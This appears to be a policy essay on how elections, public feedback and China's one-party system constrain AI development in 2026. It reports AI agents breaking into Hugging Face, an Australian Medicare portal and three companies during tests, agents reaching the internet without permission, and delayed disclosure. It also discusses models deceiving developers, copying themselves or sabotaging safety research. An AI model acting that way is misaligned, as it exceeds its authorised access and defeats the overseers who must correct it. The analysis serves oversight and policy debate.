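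Voters can still remove a governing majority on a large scale, but it is unclear whether they did so because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent of people in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true because the Times let people name any issue but counted only one, while NBC's figure includes everyone for whom AI was one large consideration among several. Voters told the Associated Press that their top concerns included the cost of living and government corruption, and 70 per cent wanted Congress to check the administration (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*,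 2026).

Hashim judges that this was not "the AI election", apart from certain local races and ballot measures. That seems right, and it shows a weakness in sanctioning. Each voter has one vote to judge everything a government has done. A president could lose because of prices despite handling AI very well, or win during a boom after handling it recklessly. A president who knows this has less reason to worry about AI policy.

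#### Votes on data centres

The local ballot measures don't have that problem, since each concerned a single issue. Voters in ten states considered 41 of them and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Overall, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centre development, as did nearly 80 per cent in Joliet, Illinois, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's somewhat different count of 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio.

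The industry lost here even though, as the campaign group Data Center Resistance claims, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans, for ten years, data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it. Many other measures are milder, and apply only to sites above 25 megawatts or for 180 days.

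These votes are the clearest case in 2026 of the public overruling AI companies directly, but they were about electricity, water, noise and land. They decide where companies may build data centres but don't restrict what anyone may do with the computers inside. They could still slow AI down. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. The votes also make existing sites more valuable, so voters who wanted less power for large technology companies may have strengthened the ones that built early.

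#### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

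NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, based partly on the groups' own figures. Gage counts only independent spending reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November and gives lower totals of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for groups that want tighter control.

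Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Those rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In the general election, Leading the Future and its allies spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

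The November elections barely tested either network's strength, because both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The Bores race also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman dropped because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed the state AI rules that its funders oppose.

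That last case looks like sanctioning, because a politician took the industry's money and then sided with the voters. Trump's behaviour is harder to interpret. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and on 29 September, five weeks before the vote, he signed the White House Accord. Worry about the election may explain part of that change, but the Accord is only a promise that nobody can enforce.

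The midterms also gave some early evidence on whether AI can help a party avoid being voted out. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024, promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, most of them sponsored by Republicans. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he still won. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to fool anyone, so their failure is weak evidence of what a far more capable system could do for an incumbent who controlled it.

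### What the new Congress can do, and when

The members elected in November take their seats on 3 January 2027. Until then the old Congress sits, including members voters have just rejected. With 54 to 56 senators, Democrats will need four to six Republicans to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so they would need 11 to 13 Republicans in the Senate and roughly 30 to 40 in the House.

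Democrats can investigate without Trump's agreement. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). From January, Democrats can back such requests with subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that technology executives will have to produce a large volume of documents. Democrats can also attach AI rules to defence or spending bills, which a president finds hard to veto.

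Democrats may find it difficult to agree on the rules. Irwin and colleagues describe several camps in the party, and one insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Progressives favour moratoria and protection for workers, some members want independent audits of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports, and others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have.

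The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require AI developers to undergo audits and would create an under secretary of commerce to license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws, but a week later she had not released a new text.

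Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down any system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying the order. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, because otherwise he will have to introduce it again. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he would be in a better position to do that.

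The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. In July an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such a case, and on its wording it probably wouldn't. This is a serious gap because in early takeoff the most capable systems might well be ones that developers still use only internally.

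The Senate has moved no faster. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill requiring an AI kill switch, but a single objection from another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The House then recessed for the campaign without acting on AI, so the approaching election delayed AI legislation by about seven weeks.

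Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks a humbled Trump might even sign it. National Law Review is more cautious, saying comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident. Caution seems wiser, since Hashim's forecast relies on Trump changing his mind about regulation. Even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act at the end of March and Trump signed it immediately, the department would have 90 days to write its rules. They would arrive nearly eight months after the election, and at the four-month doubling time AI's task length would have grown about fourfold.

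According to WLRN and Broadband Breakfast, both bills restrain companies by giving new powers to members of the president's cabinet. Those powers would help in an emergency, but a president could also use them selectively against a developer he disliked. The insurance motive could help here, because neither party knows who will hold the powers next. Democrats have to live with Trump's appointees until January 2029, and Republicans may have to live with a Democrat's appointees after that. Both parties therefore have a reason to write hearings, evidence requirements and quick appeals into the bills now.

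### Could an approaching election make a leader more dangerous?

An incumbent close to a decisive capability has more to lose by leaving office than earlier leaders did. This matters because, by Przeworski's reasoning, a defeated party leaves only if it expects to do better by competing again than by refusing to go. Suppose holding office is worth 10 points per term. A party that accepts defeat today has an even chance of winning next time, so accepting is worth 5 points. Refusing gives it a 30 per cent chance of holding office for both terms, which would be worth 20 points, but it loses 4 points to unrest whether or not it succeeds. Refusing is therefore worth 2 points, and the party leaves. If office were worth more than 40 points per term and the other numbers stayed the same, the party would do better by refusing.

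Now suppose that today's winner will get AGI and can use it to cut the loser's chance of returning to 10 per cent. Accepting defeat is now worth 1 point, while refusing is still worth 2. The party's leaders now have a reason to stay in office, even though their characters haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result, but the more permanent the winner's advantage looks, the less reason the loser has to accept defeat.

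The same pressure can make a government hurry. If an administration expects to lose in November 2028 and its developers expect a decisive system early in 2029, skipping a few months of safety tests could give it control of the system before it leaves office. George Downs and David Rocke (1994) called a related problem in war "gambling for resurrection". A leader who will otherwise lose office may take a reckless bet, because he would be removed whether he declined the bet or lost it.

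Several things count against this argument. An opposition that expects a fair vote can wait for it, so it has less reason to conspire or rush a rival AI project. Losing an election is also usually survivable. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), found that leaders who feared removal by force were more likely to start conflicts, while the risk of peaceful removal had no such effect and if anything made leaders more careful. A president who expects a safe retirement has less reason to gamble than a dictator who expects prison. Safe retirement has become less certain in the United States, where Trump faced four criminal indictments between his terms.

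The midterms passed without major disruption, but they are a weak test of this objection because the presidency wasn't at stake and nobody had a decisive AI system to protect. The more dangerous period would be the 74 days between the presidential election on 7 November 2028 and the inauguration on 20 January 2029, when a defeated administration would still command the armed forces and any national AI project. Congress could reduce the temptation by giving the incoming president's cleared staff access to the project from the day after the vote.

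Elections probably make leaders less dangerous while AI is powerful but not decisive, because leaders still expect to need voters and to spend time in opposition. As AI nears a decisive capability, the prospect of losing office could make leaders more dangerous, unless other people can stop the incumbent from using the system for himself.

### Succession in China, where no election sets a date

A Chinese leader doesn't face an election deadline. The Communist Party holds a congress every five years, next in 2027, which formally begins the selection of a new leadership. But the public can't vote out the party's general secretary, and since Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, he doesn't have to leave the presidency by a set date either.

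The lack of competitive elections gives a single-party state one advantage. A leader who expects to be in office in five years can wait for another round of safety tests, and he has no reason to rush out a system before a vote. Chinese leaders can still hurry for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind America.

A party leader with no set date for facing removal may also suspect a plot in any month, whereas an American president who wins an election knows that voters can't remove him for four years. Naming an heir would make the future more predictable, but it would also give the leader's rivals someone to gather around, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. Xi, who is 73, began his third term as party leader in 2022 without an obvious successor. If he died or fell seriously ill during a takeoff, several people might have a claim to the country's most powerful AI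 systems, with no agreed way to settle the dispute. In America, the vice-president would take over the same day.

The insurance motive is weaker in China too, though it doesn't strictly require elections. After Mao Zedong's death, party elders who had suffered in his purges introduced fixed terms and retirement ages, largely so that no later leader could treat them the same way. Like Ramseyer's politicians, they were binding successors they couldn't predict. But those elders had recently lost power and could imagine losing it again. A leader who has outlasted his term limits and filled the senior posts with people he chose has much less reason to accept such limits, and an AGI that strengthened his position would give him even less reason to do so.

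## Public feedback: whether mistakes and abuses come to light

Voters, judges and legislators can react only to what they hear about. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that a model under test has been getting onto the internet without permission. She tells her manager, who has promised a finished model by Friday. He may tell the head of the company, who may tell a regulator, who may tell a minister with the power to stop the project. Any of them can decide that it's probably nothing and not act on it.

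In a democracy, an employee whose manager ignores her warning can take it to a reporter, a lawyer or an opposition politician. Anyone whose systems the model has broken into can also complain without the developer's permission. In a single-party state, the official reporting chain could be faster, because the party can order companies to report and can act the same day. But going outside that chain is dangerous, so a warning gets through only if every superior passes it on.

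It also matters whether the warning concerns a mistake or an abuse. A ruler normally wants to know if an AI is slipping out of control. But if he ordered the AI to spy on his rivals, even a perfect internal reporting system would only send the complaint back to him.

### Famine and the dictator's dilemma

The best-known case for public feedback is the economist Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Reporters tell the government where people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to act. Sen contrasted India after independence with China, where the famine of 1958–61 killed perhaps 30 million people. Chinese local officials competed to report huge harvests, and Sen writes that at the famine's worst point the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain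 than it did.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) tested the idea across Indian states, which share a national constitution. State governments handed out more food and relief after crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers and where elections put more pressure on politicians.

The main empirical criticism of Sen is that people have starved in democracies too. Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), discusses Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, which both had elected governments and some independent newspapers. Sen's defenders can call those famines small or those democracies immature, but then the claim depends heavily on how they define famine and democracy. Sen himself wrote with Jean Drèze that ordinary deprivation in India killed more people every eight years than China's famine had. So public feedback seems to work best on sudden,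 visible disasters. It would probably work if an AI cut off a city's electricity, but if a few people gradually took over more decisions, that might get as little attention as chronic malnutrition.

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Ronald Wintrobe explains why a ruler can be badly informed even when he wants the truth, a problem he calls the "dictator's dilemma". The more power a ruler has over people, the more they fear him, and the less he can learn from what they tell him. Wintrobe was mainly interested in whether a dictator's support is genuine, but the same fear makes subordinates hide bad news.

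Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI project in ten has a serious fault. If staff report 90 per cent of such faults, a project with no reported fault has about a 1 per cent chance of having one. If fear cuts reporting to 20 per cent, that chance is about 8 per cent, so a ruler who hears of no fault has learned almost nothing. He is in a bad position because he hears the same silence as a ruler whose staff report most faults.

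### Reactors and a virus

People often illustrate this difference with two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor began to overheat at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the Associated Press had reported an emergency there by about nine. The company played down the danger, but that afternoon the state's lieutenant governor publicly contradicted it. At Chernobyl, a reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the public nothing for nearly three days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

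Both countries had missed earlier warnings. In 1977, a valve at an Ohio plant had stuck in much the same way as the one at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging colleagues to send operators new instructions, but they never went out. Soviet specialists knew of a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl design, partly from a 1975 accident near Leningrad, but nobody had properly explained it to the operators. The Americans learned from their failure much sooner. A presidential commission reported what had happened to the memo seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, while the official international account of Chernobyl blamed mainly the operators until experts revised it in 1992.

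The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and released little radiation, so American officials had much less to hide. Two accidents in 1957 are more comparable because both happened in secret weapons programmes, within two weeks of each other. The British government admitted the fire at Windscale and banned local milk within days, but withheld the full inquiry report until 1988. The Soviet government hid the explosion at Mayak, near Kyshtym, and didn't acknowledge it until 1989.

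The early weeks of COVID-19 show that a warning can get out of a closed political system and still do little good inside it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a SARS-like illness, and on 3 January police reprimanded him for it. After SARS, China had built an electronic system for hospitals to report cases straight to Beijing, but officials in Wuhan told doctors to clear cases with them first. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was grave, but the public didn't hear until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

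A copy of Li's message had meanwhile reached a Taiwanese internet forum, where a senior official at Taiwan's disease control agency happened to read it. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. This is fairly good evidence that culture doesn't explain the difference.

Larger democracies wasted much of their warning. By late January it was public knowledge that China had locked down a city of 11 million people. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than flu, while playing down the danger in public, and Britain didn't lock down until 23 March. Once China's leaders had made the problem public, they acted faster than the US or Britain. China's information problem returned in December 2022, when it dropped its restrictions. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five weeks, while Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87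 million excess deaths over two months.

Such pairs show how concealment happens, but not how much more common it is in one kind of state. People choose cases that make a good story, and nobody can count the accidents that a government hid successfully. The pairs also show that informing the public doesn't always get a government to act.

### How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to surface

Several AI incidents in 2026 allow a more direct test, because the delays between event, discovery and disclosure are partly known.

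| Incident | Event to the developer's discovery | Event to the public's hearing of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 7 days, after signs in May | 3 days, and 8 for OpenAI's role | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | At most 54 days | About 3 months | The prime minister |
| Three companies, May | About 2 to 3 months | 110 to 140 days | A newspaper |

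The attack on Hugging Face came to light fastest because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had spotted the unusual activity. However, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

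OpenAI had a much earlier chance to stop, but nobody with enough authority acted. About six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

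The Medicare case went much worse. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline in Australian time. The agent got in on 19 June, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, and it emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 because it was still 18 June in America when the breach happened.

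OpenAI knew for at least 29 of those days. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. The agency took five days to confirm the problem, and the prime minister's office heard after nine. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so a democratic government also wanted to control the news. Australians know about that plan because the government tabled almost 100 pages of its emails and texts on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

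Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed the breaches after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google argued that the public didn't need to know because the model had stopped by itself and caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). That's a poor reason, because outsiders want to know how often models enter real companies' systems, and a harmless case counts towards that as much as a harmful one.

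Reuters was also the first to connect OpenAI with agents that hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breaches after OpenAI's admission, which may well have encouraged them to do so.

### Why the law didn't require a report

As far as is known, none of these incidents came to light because a law required disclosure. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the laws' shared definition of that term probably misses the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs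 outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer may need a long investigation to decide whether all of that is true, but the government wants reports so that it can start investigating. On 10 August a California official told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law (SB 53), believes his tougher 2024 bill would have covered the attack, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill.

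Even a reported incident might stay hidden from the public. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that public-records laws don't apply to these incident reports, and that the state's emergency office sends the governor and legislature only an anonymised annual summary.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, but wants the government to receive more information about serious incidents. The safety plans that developers must publish have also helped, because outsiders can compare them with what the companies do. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which OpenAI denied (Fortune, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the federal FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours instead of California's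 usual 15 days, and three of its four triggers for a report don't require any harm to have occurred. If Congress passed the Act, it would fix much of the problem with incident reporting.

### What China requires and what it publishes

China's deadlines are stricter on paper. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators have four hours. These reports go to officials, and the measures contain no general duty to inform the public. Because the measures apply to cybersecurity, it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that merely deceived its testers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't settle this, because they exempt systems that a company hasn't offered to the public, which leaves a gap similar to California's.

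Chinese officials also want to hear about problems before anyone else does. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, free software used across much of the internet, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw.

Some criticism reaches China's leaders despite censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might lead to street protests. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, also write restricted reports for leaders about problems they can't report publicly, and citizens can send petitions and complaints. A Chinese engineer worried about a model might therefore get an urgent hearing in Beijing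 without any press coverage.

But these channels filter out some of the most important complaints. Pan and Kaiping Chen (2018) compared internal reports from a Chinese monitoring agency with the online complaints they were meant to summarise. The reports systematically left out corruption allegations against lower officials and people connected to them. An official who had approved an unsafe AI test would have the same motive to leave out a warning about it.

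Chinese developers publish some safety work. A participant in the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thread asked in 2025 whether any Chinese laboratory had a safety plan as detailed as those of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, or had seen staff resign in protest. Another cited a 2024 survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, showing that Chinese researchers were discussing AI risks as severe as extinction. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. These documents describe what developers intend to do but give outsiders little help in finding out what went wrong in a particular test.

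OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the developers behind the breaches disclosed in the summer of 2026, are all American. This doesn't show that Chinese AI is safer, because a lack of disclosed incidents is reassuring only if incidents would probably have been disclosed publicly. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents because their models were weaker or they ran fewer such tests, but they may also have reported incidents privately or failed to notice them.

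### Protecting the person who speaks

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it protects reports to managers and public authorities, not leaks to newspapers. An engineer in another role who noticed a fault by chance might have to rely on weaker general laws.

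Companies can also keep staff quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it in Vox. Employees have since become much more outspoken, and Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. Anthropic may have planned to disclose the incident anyway.

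China also encourages whistleblowing, as long as the warning goes to the authorities. In September 2019 the State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations and hidden dangers. Less than four months later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after his death from COVID-19 caused widespread public anger. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed conditions in Wuhan, went to prison for four years. A Chinese AI researcher who knows these cases has good reason to report a fault only to an official he trusts, and he may not know one.

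### Companies that keep secrets

Developers in democracies can also be very secretive. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the groups agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their review covered 7–13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the earlier signs in May. Members of Congress demanded key records and got little. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure brings a company more scrutiny than silence does, which gives the next company a reason to stay silent, as Google did.

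A more serious weakness is that all these incidents affected computers outside the developer. If a model had quietly sabotaged safety research inside its own developer, no outside victim would have complained, and reporters might have found nothing. Developers use their best systems internally first, so the most dangerous faults early in a takeoff could well be of this kind, and the American public might then know as little about them as the Chinese public.

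Americans could still force developers to disclose the facts. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, California's has opened an investigation, and a new congressional majority will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Nobody outside the Chinese Communist Party can force disclosure from a developer the party wants to protect. But subpoenas usually follow a public scandal, so these powers would be much more useful to democracies if the law also required regular reports on internal models.

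### AI that informs autocrats or misleads voters

AI might solve the dictator's dilemma. An AI auditor has no career to protect, and it could read every message between a laboratory and a ministry and report to the leader what his officials left out. It would probably find many omissions. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35 per cent.

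AI auditors could make a single-party state much better at catching mistakes. They would be less good at detecting what people think, since people who censor themselves leave little honest text for an AI to learn from, a problem the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". They are also a doubtful remedy for loss of control, because they might have the same hidden faults as the systems they check. And they wouldn't restrain the leader, who would learn about everyone else's abuses without having his own exposed.

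In a democracy, AI could instead weaken feedback by changing what voters believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. A government or developer could use such a system to talk millions of people out of worrying about an accident, in conversations that no journalist would see. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and many voters outside an experiment would close the chat.

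Hiding a warning among false reports might be easier than arguing against it. If hoaxes already reached the inbox in Canberra, AI could send it thousands of plausible false reports a day, and staff might miss a real one. Governments could use AI to sort the messages, but they would then depend on it to recognise a warning about systems like itself.

Persuasion should work least well on things people can check. Voters know what they pay for electricity, which may be partly why the industry lost the data centre votes in November despite its spending. Persuasion should work better on the question of whether an unreleased model is safe, which almost no voters can judge for themselves.

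## Restraints inside a single-party state

The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades breaking up organisations that might one day compete with it, such as independent churches and trade unions. A superhuman AI that nobody in the party controlled would be a far more serious competitor. So a party that cares mainly about its own power might guard against a rogue AI even without a court or an election to make it act.

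### The case for a party that fears rivals

Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies China's elite, set out much of this case in a May 2025 interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expected to run any large Chinese AI project. Ding had said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih thinks Chinese leaders fear that someone abroad, or even inside the party, will use AI to take power from the party, so they want to be able to stop everything.

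He expects the party to place people with authority to halt an AI system in government agencies and in companies that use AI. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had at least one person who could shut a system down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do so.

The party has stopped powerful companies before. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. An American government that tried either would have faced lawsuits and lobbyists, and it would probably have needed a new law for the tutoring ban.

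Some people who fear a rogue AI above everything else trust the party to deal with this danger precisely because they think it is so hungry for power. Their reasoning has some merit. When a new model looks dangerous, the head of a Californian developer has to think about investors and competitors, while a Chinese official may have superiors who would rather lose a year of growth than risk losing control.

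But the power to shut down an AI reduces the danger only if officials watch for the right problem. When Patel asked what would make somebody use that power, Shih gave the example of an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. An official watching for that would monitor what the system tells the public. That official could miss a model that copied itself to another data centre or hid a flaw in its successor's training, because it might do so without producing any banned material.

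The party may also not be watching closely enough. Asia Society reports that neither the Chinese nor the American government had much idea of what DeepSeek was achieving before it became famous in January 2025. DeepSeek wasn't hiding a dangerous system, so this didn't test the party's ability to stop one, but officials can't stop a project whose progress they haven't noticed. The official with the power to shut a project down also has a career to protect. If he halts a national champion over a false alarm, he may never get another post, so he would feel the same fear that makes subordinates hide bad news.

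Shih also says the party's leaders will accept deaths and slower growth rather than let banks or scientists become more independent. During the pandemic, he says, the government believed experts who told it that the Western mRNA vaccines were better, but it sold only Chinese vaccines, to help its own drug companies. A party like that has a strong reason to stop an AI that might overthrow it, and a much weaker one to stop an AI that harms the public but leaves the party in charge.

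### What Beijing has slowed, and why

Chinese official texts openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024 a government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's group of about two dozen top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese researchers are also publishing more on the safety of frontier AI. Concordia AI counted about 26 papers a month in the year to May 2025, up from 11 a month the year before.

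The framework is guidance, however, and doesn't require developers to prove that they can shut a model down. China's binding rules are mostly about content. The 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that might sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones. A model could meet all these requirements and still deceive the engineers who trained it.

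Still, the content rules give Beijing a review process that Washington lacks. Asia Society notes that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. Officials who can hold back a model for political reasons could use the same forms and staff to hold one back for safety reasons next year, but they would need different tests, and powers over systems that developers use only internally.

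Some Chinese rules address harm to users. Since 15 July 2026 China has regulated chatbots that imitate human companions, and an early draft of the regulation required a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. The regulation is a safety measure, but it deals with emotional dependence, which has little to do with whether anyone can control a much more capable system.

The labour rulings are meant to protect jobs, though people can easily mistake that motive for concern about AI's dangers. In a case that Beijing's authorities publicised in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker who collected map data. The panel decided that the company's switch to AI was its own business choice, not the kind of unforeseeable change that justifies a dismissal. Such rulings make AI less profitable, because a company that automates a job may have to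 keep paying the person who did it. They may slow the spread of AI in offices somewhat, but they don't limit the size or danger of the next model.

China's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips slow its own frontier developers more directly. The United States relaxed its export controls to allow sales of the chip, but the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy it. According to Asia Society, remarks in 2026 by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

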